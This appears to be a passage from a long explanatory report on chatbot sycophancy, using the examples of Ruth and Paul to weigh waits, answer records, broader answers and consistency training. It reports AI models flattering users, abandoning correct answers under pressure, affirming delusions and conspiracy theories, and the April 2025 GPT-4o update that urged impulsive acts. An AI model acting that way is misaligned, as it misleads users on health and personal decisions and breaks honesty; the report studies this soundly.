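There is some evidence that disagreement can backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from political values, and reports that those with more extreme views may have become more entrenched. That finding is exploratory and comes from reading the conversations. In *Just the Facts*, belief in conspiracy theories fell even among the most convinced participants. The results may differ because conspiracy theories make factual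 claims that evidence can contradict, while disputes about values often don't involve such claims.

### Which side the facts come from

In both the experiments on agreement and those on conspiracy theories, facts and arguments changed beliefs more than flattery or rapport did, which suggests much the same mechanism. The main difference is that researchers had the AI support the user's view in the agreement experiments and oppose it in the conspiracy theory experiments.

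Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reversed the instructions and found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory, and a later correction could undo the effect when it argued for one. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to make them. The instruction presumably helps because it is hard to argue for a popular conspiracy theory using only true statements. It will protect people less when true but selective facts can support a belief, as with Ruth, who is tired and does crave salt.

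It will be weaker still for private beliefs. The man who quarrelled with his sister is the chatbot's only source about the quarrel, so it can suggest that she may see things differently but can't supply facts he left out.

Outside an experiment, nobody assigns Ruth a chatbot that will argue with her, and even people who have tried one may not go back. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who had heard that the model was politically biased were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. An ordinary answer's effect on her belief will depend on how much of the opposing case it includes unprompted. The default chatbot seems to have included very little in the number game, where it left people more confident and mostly wrong, but it included enough to help in the 30 decisions.

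### What the experiments hold fixed

These experiments all vary what the AI tells people, but none varies how easy it is to ask again. Batista and Griffiths gave everyone three rounds. Cheng and colleagues gave people eight rounds in the live experiment and a single reply in the other two. In the 30 decisions, everyone with a chatbot had at most four minutes. The experiments can show that agreement strengthens a belief, but not whether a fee or a delay would have kept people from finding that agreement.

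Batista and Griffiths' model gives some reason to expect that limiting the number of replies would limit false confidence, because each additional reply in the model makes a person surer. But a limit would also have meant that people in the number game saw fewer of the random sequences that helped them most.

An experiment could settle this by charging some participants a small fee for each new answer, or making them wait a few minutes, while others ask freely. All participants would need to be able to start a fresh chat after a "no". Some should begin with a false belief that an adviser has rightly rejected, like Ruth, and others with a true belief that an adviser has wrongly rejected, like Paul. The researchers could then compare how many in each group gave up and how many ended up believing the truth.

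## Product designs that could replace the lost protection

A company could build the fee or the wait from that experiment into a real chatbot. Either would restore one effect of the old search costs, a limit on how many times Ruth asked. Going from doctor to doctor also left the doctors' refusals in a medical file and in her husband's memory, and exposed her to people who disagreed with her. Software could restore those effects too, and more selectively than a doctor's fee did.

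### Limits on asking again

Suppose a chatbot makes Ruth wait ten minutes before it answers the same question again. At 33 cents a minute, this raises her cost of asking from 33 cents to 3.63 dollars. If a chatbot's "yes" is worth 50 dollars to her, she now has reason to ask only when her chance of getting one is above 7%, up from 0.7%. That probably overstates the deterrent, since she can make dinner while she waits. But Chen and Heese's participants typically stopped after five free draws, so even a small delay might end the searches of people who don't care much.

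A chatbot could answer Ruth immediately the first two times she asks and make her wait only from the third time on. Unlike a doctor's fee, this would not discourage the first additional opinion, which corrected the most errors in the earlier example of 100 patients. This design would prevent more errors than it caused, as long as most advisers could recognise Paul's disease.

The software would have to recognise Ruth's question when she rewords it. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checks a computer can run, includes a rule that could help. An AI model reads a conversation and decides whether the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rewording a request counts as raising it again, but asking a new question or adding information that changes what the user needs doesn't. Under this rule, all of Ruth's rewordings would count, but a new blood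 result from Paul wouldn't.

The rule also counts users who report that the suggested solution didn't work. That makes sense for spotting an unresolved complaint, but in medicine a failed treatment is evidence about the cause. If a chatbot attributed Paul's tiredness to poor sleep, and he then slept well for a month but got weaker, he would have a good reason to ask again.

Ruth's easiest way round any limit is to open another company's chatbot. Only a record shared between companies, like the databases that show doctors a patient's opioid prescriptions, could stop her, and few people would want their health questions kept in one. The limit could also leave her worse informed if she gave up on chatbots and went to a website that sells adrenal supplements, where she is unlikely to read about sleep apnoea.

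Some laws already require interruptions, though for a different purpose. MSUToday (2026) describes a New York law under which companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, must remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California passed a similar law in October 2025, focused more narrowly on minors. The article urges caution because these reminders lack strong research evidence. Ruth would probably never see a reminder, since she can ask five questions in five minutes. She also already knows that a chatbot isn't human, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement had much the same effect whether people thought it came from a person or a machine.

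Ruth's searches are too short for a reminder to take a break. Such a reminder would be more relevant to the people in Claude's chat logs who asked "am I wrong" over dozens of messages, because it would interrupt a conversation in which each answer led to another question.

### Steps that make people think first

A chatbot could make Ruth think before it answers, instead of making her wait. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* how Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. The 2021 forcing steps did more than explanations to stop people following an AI's wrong suggestions, but people often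 found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

Newer results are mixed. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One forcing step asked them to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another asked what would happen if a key step changed. The assumptions question reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't make the task feel more demanding. Combining the two steps was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose its design by asking users would have ended up with the less effective one.

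*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from an AI. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet tested forcing steps against manipulative design in longer AI conversations.

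These experiments concern people who trust an AI too much, but Ruth can distrust one when it disagrees with her, so a step that asks her to look for faults in the answer might only help her dismiss a refusal. Asking for her own view first could also backfire, because it would show the model which answer she wants. It might be better to ask her, before the chatbot answers, what test result would change her mind.

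Another option is a chatbot that asks users for facts. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with the Wayfinding AI, which asks users for more context about their health questions. Users of the Wayfinding AI supplied clarifying details much more often, for instance that a rash was painful and itchy. Users of the ordinary chatbot were more likely to change the subject or end the conversation early.

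Questions like these slow people down, but they also give a chatbot better information for its answer. It could ask Ruth whether she snores, and Paul whether his doctor ran the stimulation test. Both might then get closer to the right diagnosis, which no waiting period could achieve. The comparison covers how people conversed, though, and a longer exchange doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. Ruth could also get around the questions by not mentioning that her cortisol result was normal.

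### A record of earlier answers

When Ruth asks again, the chatbot could display a short notice above its answer. The notice would list the dates she had asked before, the answers she got, and the main reason for them, such as her normal stimulation test. It would end with a question about whether anything had changed. She would no longer have to rely in September on her memory of what she heard in March.

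This design appears to be untested. The closest evidence is Enke's experiment with hidden numbers, in which a simple reminder cut people's neglect of the missing evidence by about half. Unlike Ruth, though, his participants had no stake in the answer.

A record of earlier answers would be particularly useful with a model that sometimes changes its answer for no good reason. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a University of Arizona experiment in which seven models affirmed a repeated false statement in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. If each response were independent, someone who repeated the statement ten times would get at least one "yes" less than 1% of the time from the steadiest model and 73% of the time from the least steady. A user who remembered only the "yes" would think the chatbot agreed, but seeing it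 beside nine refusals would show the user that the chatbot was unreliable.

The record has to be separate from the memory that chatbots use to tailor their answers to the user. Researcher Dana Calacci told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. The notice needs to preserve the earlier answers and the test results behind them, and it can leave out Ruth's opinions.

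Paul would also benefit from seeing the chatbot's reasons. Suppose it told him three times that his adrenal glands were probably fine. Three such answers look like strong evidence, but they may all depend on the same assumption, that his doctor ran the right test. If the notice states that assumption, Paul can see that it is false and correct it, instead of being needlessly discouraged by the count alone.

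Ruth can get round the record by deleting it, using another account or asking somewhere else. She can also read every entry and decide that the chatbot just repeats what ordinary doctors believe. If she shows the record to her husband as proof that she has hidden nothing, he would still have to wonder about other companies' chatbots, because the record covers only one.

### Answers that are broader than the question

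Neither a wait nor a record helps someone whose first answer is misleading. Ruth's neighbour might ask once about the symptoms of adrenal fatigue, get a list that seems to fit him and never ask again. To protect him, the first answer has to include information he didn't ask for.

In the most thorough research on this, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with a total of 9,906 people. They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what search terms they would use to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged whether each term leaned one way. On every topic, people tended to choose terms that leaned towards what they already believed.

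The two researchers then randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their search terms.

| Topic | Terms that leaned one way | Correlation between belief and wording | Effect of the assigned term on later belief, in standard deviations |
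|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Social impact of bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Most people chose fairly neutral search terms, and their beliefs explained at most 6% of the variation in wording. The correlation between beliefs and wording was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. But a one-sided term could have a large effect on beliefs once someone used it. When 251 people were assigned different terms but saw identical results, their beliefs didn't differ, so the search results caused the effect.

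In another study, 674 people chose a food or drink and typed their own search terms, but a custom search engine secretly showed them results for either the item's benefits or its risks. Those who saw the benefits rated the item 4.30 for healthiness, compared with 3.62 for those who saw the risks. The paper reports this effect as 1.97 standard deviations, but its test statistics imply about 0.35.

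The wording of a search also affected what people did. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

Few people seemed to be looking for confirmation on purpose. In the four studies that report a figure, between 5% and 11% said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, and the effects remained when the researchers left these people out. This suggests that motivated search is not the main source of one-sided questions, at least on the topics studied. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky says that they picked topics on which people were likely to want full information, and that the answers would be quite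 different for heated political issues. People may also fail to notice their own motives. For example, Ruth would say that she just wants to know what is wrong with her.

AI answers had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky gave 774 people answers that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written to one-sided questions. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, answers to opposite questions moved people's beliefs apart by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. Urminsky describes the usual answer as about three paragraphs on what the user asked, followed by a caveat. If a chatbot gives Ruth's neighbour a long list of symptoms and then mentions that some doctors dispute the diagnosis, the caveat may not be enough to offset the list.

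### Prompting the user or changing the tool

Leaving users to correct the problem themselves was not very effective. In one study of 130 people, half did a second search, and their final beliefs were tied to their original ones at least as closely as after a single search. In another study, some people were asked before searching to consider how the opposite term might change their beliefs. This reduced the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. Leung and Urminsky say such prompts have limited efficacy, but halving the gap seems to me a useful design target.

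The prompt may have worked partly because it hinted at what the researchers expected, and people might start to ignore it if they saw it every day.

Changing the tool was more reliable. In one study, 770 people researched how thinking ability changes with age. Those who saw a balanced set of results formed a more favourable view of older people's abilities than those who saw results for their own search terms (3.88 against 3.28). In a smaller study, alternating ordinary results with broader ones also changed people's beliefs about caffeine.

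In the test closest to Ruth's situation, Leung and Urminsky used two chatbots and 793 people. They told one chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros, cons and several perspectives. Both had a limit of about 250 words. People who got the broader answers again had a more favourable view of ageing (3.98 against 3.40), and they rated the answers as no less useful or relevant.

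These studies didn't check people's beliefs against the truth, so a change in average belief may not be a gain in accuracy. An earlier study in the series used a more relevant measure, how firmly people held on to their initial beliefs. If one person began a point more favourable to caffeine than another, the gap between them was 0.64 points after they searched in their own words and 0.55 points after they searched for "benefits and risks", which is a modest improvement.

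A chatbot or search engine could also reword the question before answering it. An early AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for pros and cons. According to Urminsky, the effect of one-sided wording disappeared on the topics where Bing did this. Bing didn't do it consistently, and the effect remained for caffeine.

For Ruth, the best rewording would replace "symptoms of adrenal fatigue" with a question about what causes long-term tiredness when cortisol is normal. The answer would then include sleep apnoea. Asking for the pros and cons of adrenal fatigue would be less helpful, because it would present an unsupported diagnosis as one side of an open debate. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results can expose some people to more misinformation. They also warn that the benefits may not extend to people with strong views, so the design might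 protect Ruth's neighbour better than Ruth. Ruth can also bypass the rewording by telling the chatbot to list only the symptoms.

Tone may affect whether people listen to a chatbot that challenges them. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which 1,035 Americans discussed their deeply held political positions with a chatbot that challenged those positions. People became less extreme after talking to a version that acknowledged their view, paraphrased it and asked questions. Dolan's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (2026) reports that people with strong conspiracy beliefs tended to respond well to balanced news chatbots. But Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. People may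 accept a chatbot that offers several views more readily than one that contradicts them.

### An example that others couldn't reproduce

Search tools change quickly, so one-sided wording may not have the same effect today. In *Confirmation bias in search*, Tom Stafford recounts asking Google whether Sheffield was an unsafe city. The answer described it as the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, although it is the only major city there. When he asked whether Sheffield was safe, the answer described it as one of the safest major cities in the UK. He posted the example on social media, and people who tried the same thing replied that their answers to the two questions didn't differ.

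Stafford realised that he had stopped looking after finding one example that confirmed what he expected. He then tried a different search engine, Brave, while hiding his identity. When he asked whether the British prime minister Keir Starmer was failing, he got a plain "yes", but when he asked whether Starmer was succeeding, the answer was more ambiguous. A question about the dangers of vaccination returned a description of side effects, while one about its safety returned an answer that began with reassurance. Those two answers are compatible, since a safe vaccine can have side effects.

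His second test shows that the effect can still happen, but it can't explain why others failed to reproduce his first, because he had changed search engines. He suggests that personalised results and the choice of topic may both matter. A company would therefore need to keep testing its own product with many pairs of questions.

Stafford also doubts that opposite questions should always get identical answers, because the wording helps show what someone wants to know. A person who asks about a drug's dangers may be deciding whether to stop taking it. A broader answer should still begin with the dangers.

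### Why companies may prefer agreement

Broad answers did not lower people's ratings in Leung and Urminsky's studies, but people had little invested in caffeine or ageing. Hall and Hart (2026) used more personal topics in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to a Korean article about the experiment, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

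People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in greater depth and felt they had learned more. People liked and enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as the validating one, and it made them think about as little.

Stanford University reports that people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the agreeable AI, even though it made them less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues write that the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement" (quoted in WYSU, 2026). A company that wants people to return therefore has a reason to keep its chatbot agreeable.

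Hall and Hart's experiment involved one conversation about one kind of problem. It measured whether people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. People might come to value a chatbot that challenges them after it helps them avoid a mistake, or they might stop using it.

Changing an existing product can also upset its users. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some people grieve when an update changes an AI companion's personality. A company might find it easier to add a record or a broader answer than to make a familiar chatbot more critical.

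The default matters because some people act on what the AI tells them. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, of whom 44% had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 18% said they had followed its advice in a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show whether the AI changed their minds or confirmed what they had already decided.

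### Privacy, autonomy and people who are right

A record that helps Ruth remember also preserves things she may want forgotten. A participant in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) worried that a human might eventually forget personal information but "a chatbot will never forget". If Ruth expects her questions to remain on file, she may be too embarrassed to ask them. This embarrassment would restore an old search cost and deter Paul as well.

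People don't necessarily object to a chatbot storing their conversations. In *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025), all 14 participants wanted the chatbot to keep previous conversations in some form. One suggested it ask permission first, and others wanted to save their transcripts locally and delete them from the platform. Ruth could likewise keep her record on her own phone. This would weaken the protection, because she could delete the record whenever it became inconvenient. But an insurer or a court might obtain a record she couldn't delete.

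The objection from autonomy is that Ruth is an adult asking lawful questions about her own body, and a software company has no obvious authority to decide that they are settled. The objection is strongest against waits, which burden her whether or not she learns anything. A notice or a broader answer leaves her free to disagree. Rewording her question is acceptable for the same reason if she can see the new wording, as Bing's users could, and change it back.

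Companies could let users choose whether to get broader answers. In a small study by Leung and Urminsky, 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But they might not use it. In Chen and Yang's experiment, barely half the students activated a free tool for reading blocked websites. If broader answers were the default and people could switch them off, Ruth's neighbour would probably leave them on. Ruth might switch them off, but she would at least know she had.

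Paul has the most to lose from a badly designed limit. He may be asking a chatbot because he can't afford another doctor, while someone with more money could avoid the delay by paying for a second service or an appointment. A wait could be dangerous if he is vomiting and close to fainting, which can be signs of a life-threatening adrenal crisis. Any limit would therefore need an exception for urgent symptoms, but Ruth could learn to mention them to avoid the wait. The record and the questions about testing carry less of this risk, because they could show Paul that his doctor never ran the stimulation test.

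## Training models to give the same answer however they are asked

Ruth can get round a wait, a record or a broader answer by opening a new account or rewording her question. Neither would help her if the model gave the same well-founded answer every time. Framing consistency means giving the same substantive answer however a question is worded and whatever view the asker reveals. A consistent model can still be gentler with someone who is upset, and it should change its answer when it gets new facts. But it wouldn't call adrenal fatigue a recognised disease just because Ruth says she is sure she has it.

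With such a model, the company wouldn't have to keep a record of her questions or make Paul wait.

### How low the flip rate has to be

Suppose a model normally gives Ruth a well-founded "no", but each new wording has an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer to "yes". If she tries ten wordings, she has a 40% chance of getting at least one "yes" (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If training cuts the flip rate to 0.5%, that chance falls to 5%.

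| Wordings tried | Chance of a "yes" at a 5% flip rate | Chance of a "yes" at a 0.5% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |

A low enough flip rate could also stop her from asking another question. In the earlier example, a chatbot's "yes" was worth 50 dollars to Ruth, and each question took a minute of her time, worth 33 cents. At a 5% flip rate, another question is worth 2.50 dollars to her, but at 0.5% it is worth 25 cents, less than the 33 cents of time it takes.

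These figures assume that flips are independent. If the model always flipped on the same 5% of beliefs, her chance would stay at 5%, so her chance after ten tries on a real model is probably between 5% and 40%.

Some models change their answers much more readily than this. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, asked only "are you sure?", changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks. Some of those changes presumably corrected a mistake, so 46% isn't the rate at which models give in to false beliefs.

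Confirming a rate as low as 0.5% takes a lot of testing. A model with that rate would get through 100 wordings without a flip 61% of the time. A company would need about 600 wordings in a row without a flip to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%.

### How models learn to agree

Companies usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. It then learns to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the third stage, people compare pairs of answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce answers more like the ones people preferred. Often a second model learns to predict people's choices and scores most of the answers.

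Sycophancy is usually blamed on the third stage. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that, in the comparisons people had made, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and the scoring models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

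If a model agrees with the user in half of its draft answers, and raters score those drafts slightly higher on average, training will make agreement more common, even if the raters don't intend it.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

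According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. It has since said that it will treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

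Most sycophancy may start before models are trained on human preferences, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. It used three measures of sycophancy: how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

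The stages also affected the three measures differently. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of echoing opinions from about 72% to between 80% and 92%, but made the models less likely to drop a correct answer.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's account. The three models learned from fixed sets of compared answers, while OpenAI had added a reward from live users' clicks. Supervised fine-tuning could create most of the tendency, and a badly chosen reward could still make it much worse. But if Yang and colleagues are right, a company has to fix the example answers its own staff selected as well as its ratings, or most of the problem will remain.

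Raters are sometimes right to prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. For example, if Paul writes that his doctor should have run the stimulation test, the best answer agrees with him.

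### Training on pairs of prompts

The most direct way to train a model to answer consistently is to show it the same question with and without the user's opinion. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early version of this method. It found that models agreed with plainly wrong sums when the user did, even though they could identify the sums as wrong when the user gave no opinion. Extra training on artificial examples reduced this. The training worked best after the researchers removed examples containing claims that the model couldn't correctly identify as true or false.

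Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, take the correct behaviour from the model itself. They first record its answer to a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is. They then add a line in which the user says they like the answer 5, and train the model to respond as it did before. A second version trains the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match its activity on the plain question.

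The researchers tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model did not choose the suggested answer.

| Model | Before | After training on answers | After training on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
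| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

When the same questions were asked without a suggestion, training on answers changed the models' scores by less than two points in either direction. Training on internal activity lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 2.5 points.

The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. When Irpan and colleagues used answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target, Gemini's score on the plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Another common method, which rewards the good answer and penalises the bad one, was the most effective on the smallest model, but it reduced Gemini's avoidance from 86% to 73%.

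Even the successful training, which made a respectable gain on single questions, can do little to stop a user who keeps asking until the model agrees. Gemini picked the suggested wrong answer 14% of the time before training and 10.8% afterwards. If Ruth had those chances on each of ten independent tries, she would get at least one "yes" 78% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. This calculation is harsh on the training, because some of those picks were ordinary errors rather than agreement with the suggestion, and repeated tries are unlikely to be independent.

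The pairs also cover only one kind of framing. A program can easily add "I like answer A" to thousands of questions. Writing a neutral version of "what are the symptoms of adrenal fatigue?" is much harder, because someone first has to notice that the question assumes the condition exists.

### Questions, instructions and combined answers

Some methods don't change the model's training. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. Some were plain claims, while others began "I believe" or "I am convinced". They gave all 440 questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI models grade the answers for sycophancy.

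Answers to questions were hardly sycophantic. Answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy grading scale, and scores rose the more certain the user sounded. The researchers therefore tried having each statement turned into a question before the model answered it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. In their statistical model, that instruction lowered the sycophancy score by 0.62 units, compared with 0.97 when the model rephrased the statement itself before answering and 1.68 when a separate model did the rephrasing.

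Using a separate model to rephrase the question may work best because the model that answers isn't shown how sure the user was. But the rephrasing could also remove useful information. If Ruth writes that she is convinced she has adrenal fatigue although her stimulation test was normal, the rephrased question has to include the test result but leave out her conviction.

Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the grading, since a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, notes that the experiments used single artificial messages on topics without a clear right answer. Ruth's question does have a right answer. She may also already be asking a question, such as "what are the symptoms of adrenal fatigue?", so rephrasing statements as questions wouldn't remove her assumption that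 the condition exists.

A simple instruction did better in another setting. Lee mentions a Georgia Tech simulation, reported in October 2026, in which telling a chatbot not to just agree reduced by 73.8% the answers that went along with a user's delusions. If an instruction cut Ruth's 5% flip rate by the same proportion, to 1.3%, her chance of a "yes" in ten tries would fall from 40% to 12%. It might not, because delusions may be easier for a model to detect than an ordinary mistake about adrenal glands.

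Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, adjust the model's internal activity instead. They give the model pairs of prompts that differ only in their slant, such as one asking what evidence supports the view that the flavouring MSG is harmful and another asking what evidence challenges it. From the difference in the model's internal activity, they get a direction that roughly represents the slant. They then run several copies of the model, each shifted by a different amount along that direction, and blend the copies' predictions for every word, with weights that depend on how slanted the user's prompt is.

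They counted how often three small models answered a question correctly in all three of its wordings: neutral, positive and negative. This measure suits Ruth's case much better than average accuracy, because she needs only one bad answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama answered 43% to 52% of questions correctly, depending on the wording, but only 4% correctly in all three wordings. If its errors on the three wordings had been independent, the figure would have been about 11%. So a wording that helped on one question must often have hurt on another.

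Blending raised Llama's figure from 4% to 23% and Mistral's from 30% to 59%. Across the three models and three sets of questions, it improved this measure in eight of nine cases. The exception was Llama on general-knowledge questions, where blending raised accuracy on each wording by two to four points but lowered the share it got right in all three wordings from 59% to 50%. Checking only average accuracy would have shown an improvement and missed this drop.

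Kim and Torr also had copies of the same model debate one another, which worsened Mistral's figure on TruthfulQA from 30% to 12%. They attribute this to the copies sharing the same slant and reinforcing it.

### Models that stop listening

A model could pass most tests for sycophancy by never changing its answer. Such a model would be useless to Paul if he came back with a low result from the stimulation test that his first doctor never ran.

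Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested how models respond to both pressure and evidence. When a model's first answer was right, they said they thought a particular wrong answer was correct and asked if the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, they gave it a passage of evidence pointing to the right one. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

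Before any extra training, three of the four small models gave up between 50% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, while the fourth, Qwen3, gave up 17%. When given evidence, the four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers, but this share fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the same evidence began with "I think". Paul may therefore do better to paste in his laboratory report than to describe it.

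Training the models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. The most extreme case was Llama 3.1 on a fact-checking task. After training, it abandoned correct answers less often (down 33 points), but it also corrected wrong answers less often (down 54 points).

Suppose a chatbot with roughly those rates advises 80 patients like Ruth, who push back without new evidence, and 20 like Paul, who bring some. Before the training, it gives in to about 73 of the 80 and corrects itself for 16 of the 20. Afterwards, it gives in to 47 and corrects itself for 5. The training reduces the number of changed answers from about 89 to 52, but the share of those changes that are right also falls, from 18% to 10%.

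On questions about little-known people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 both firmer and better at using evidence, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training on both skills together also helped, though each model still failed to improve at both on at least one of the four tasks. Qwen3 was the hardest to improve. Training it to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four tasks.

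Ma and colleagues offer a reason for the difficulty. Many of the same parts of a model are active when it gives in to pressure and when it accepts evidence, so reducing one behaviour tends to reduce the other.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistency training starts from the model's answer to the plain question. If that answer is wrong, the training can make the model repeat the mistake more reliably. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training worsened a model's existing bad behaviour.

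Suppose a chatbot advises the earlier group of 100 patients. It correctly tells the 80 like Ruth that their adrenal glands are fine and 16 of the 20 like Paul to get another test, but it wrongly reassures the other 4. Everyone told "no" to another test then tries ten wordings. At a 5% flip rate, about 32 of the 80 get a mistaken "yes", and between one and two of the 4 get the advice they need. At 0.5%, only about 4 of the 80 get a mistaken "yes", but the 4 who were wrongly reassured have very little chance of being corrected.

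The lower flip rate looks worthwhile because it prevents 28 mistakes for every one or two corrections lost. But if Paul's disease is so unusual that the chatbot misses it in 16 of the 20, five or six corrections are lost. Each missed correction could mean a death, while most of the 28 mistakes would lead to someone taking a useless supplement. Better medical knowledge would help both groups more than consistency could.

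It can also be hard to decide what a consistent model should ignore. "I'm convinced I have adrenal fatigue" is an opinion, and "my morning cortisol was low" is evidence. "I'm sure I've been worse since I stopped the steroid cream" is both. Stopping steroids suddenly can cause adrenal insufficiency, so a model that has learned to discount whatever follows "I'm sure" might miss the most important fact in the conversation. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much and that they didn't test for this exhaustively.

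The man who quarrelled with his sister is the only source for what happened, so his question has no neutral version. One test that Yang and colleagues describe avoids this problem by using 1,591 pairs of posts about personal conflicts, each pair telling the same story once from each side. A model that clears both people of blame is probably favouring whoever is speaking. A company could also train a model on such pairs, although clearing both people is sometimes right, because some quarrels are nobody's fault.

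Most of this research also tests only one or two messages, while the most worrying conversations in Claude's logs ran to dozens. A model that gives the same answer to ten wordings in ten new chats might still change its answer after an hour of argument in a single chat. 404 Media describes a study that held extended conversations with several chatbots and defined in advance which responses would count as failures, such as returning a user's romantic feelings.

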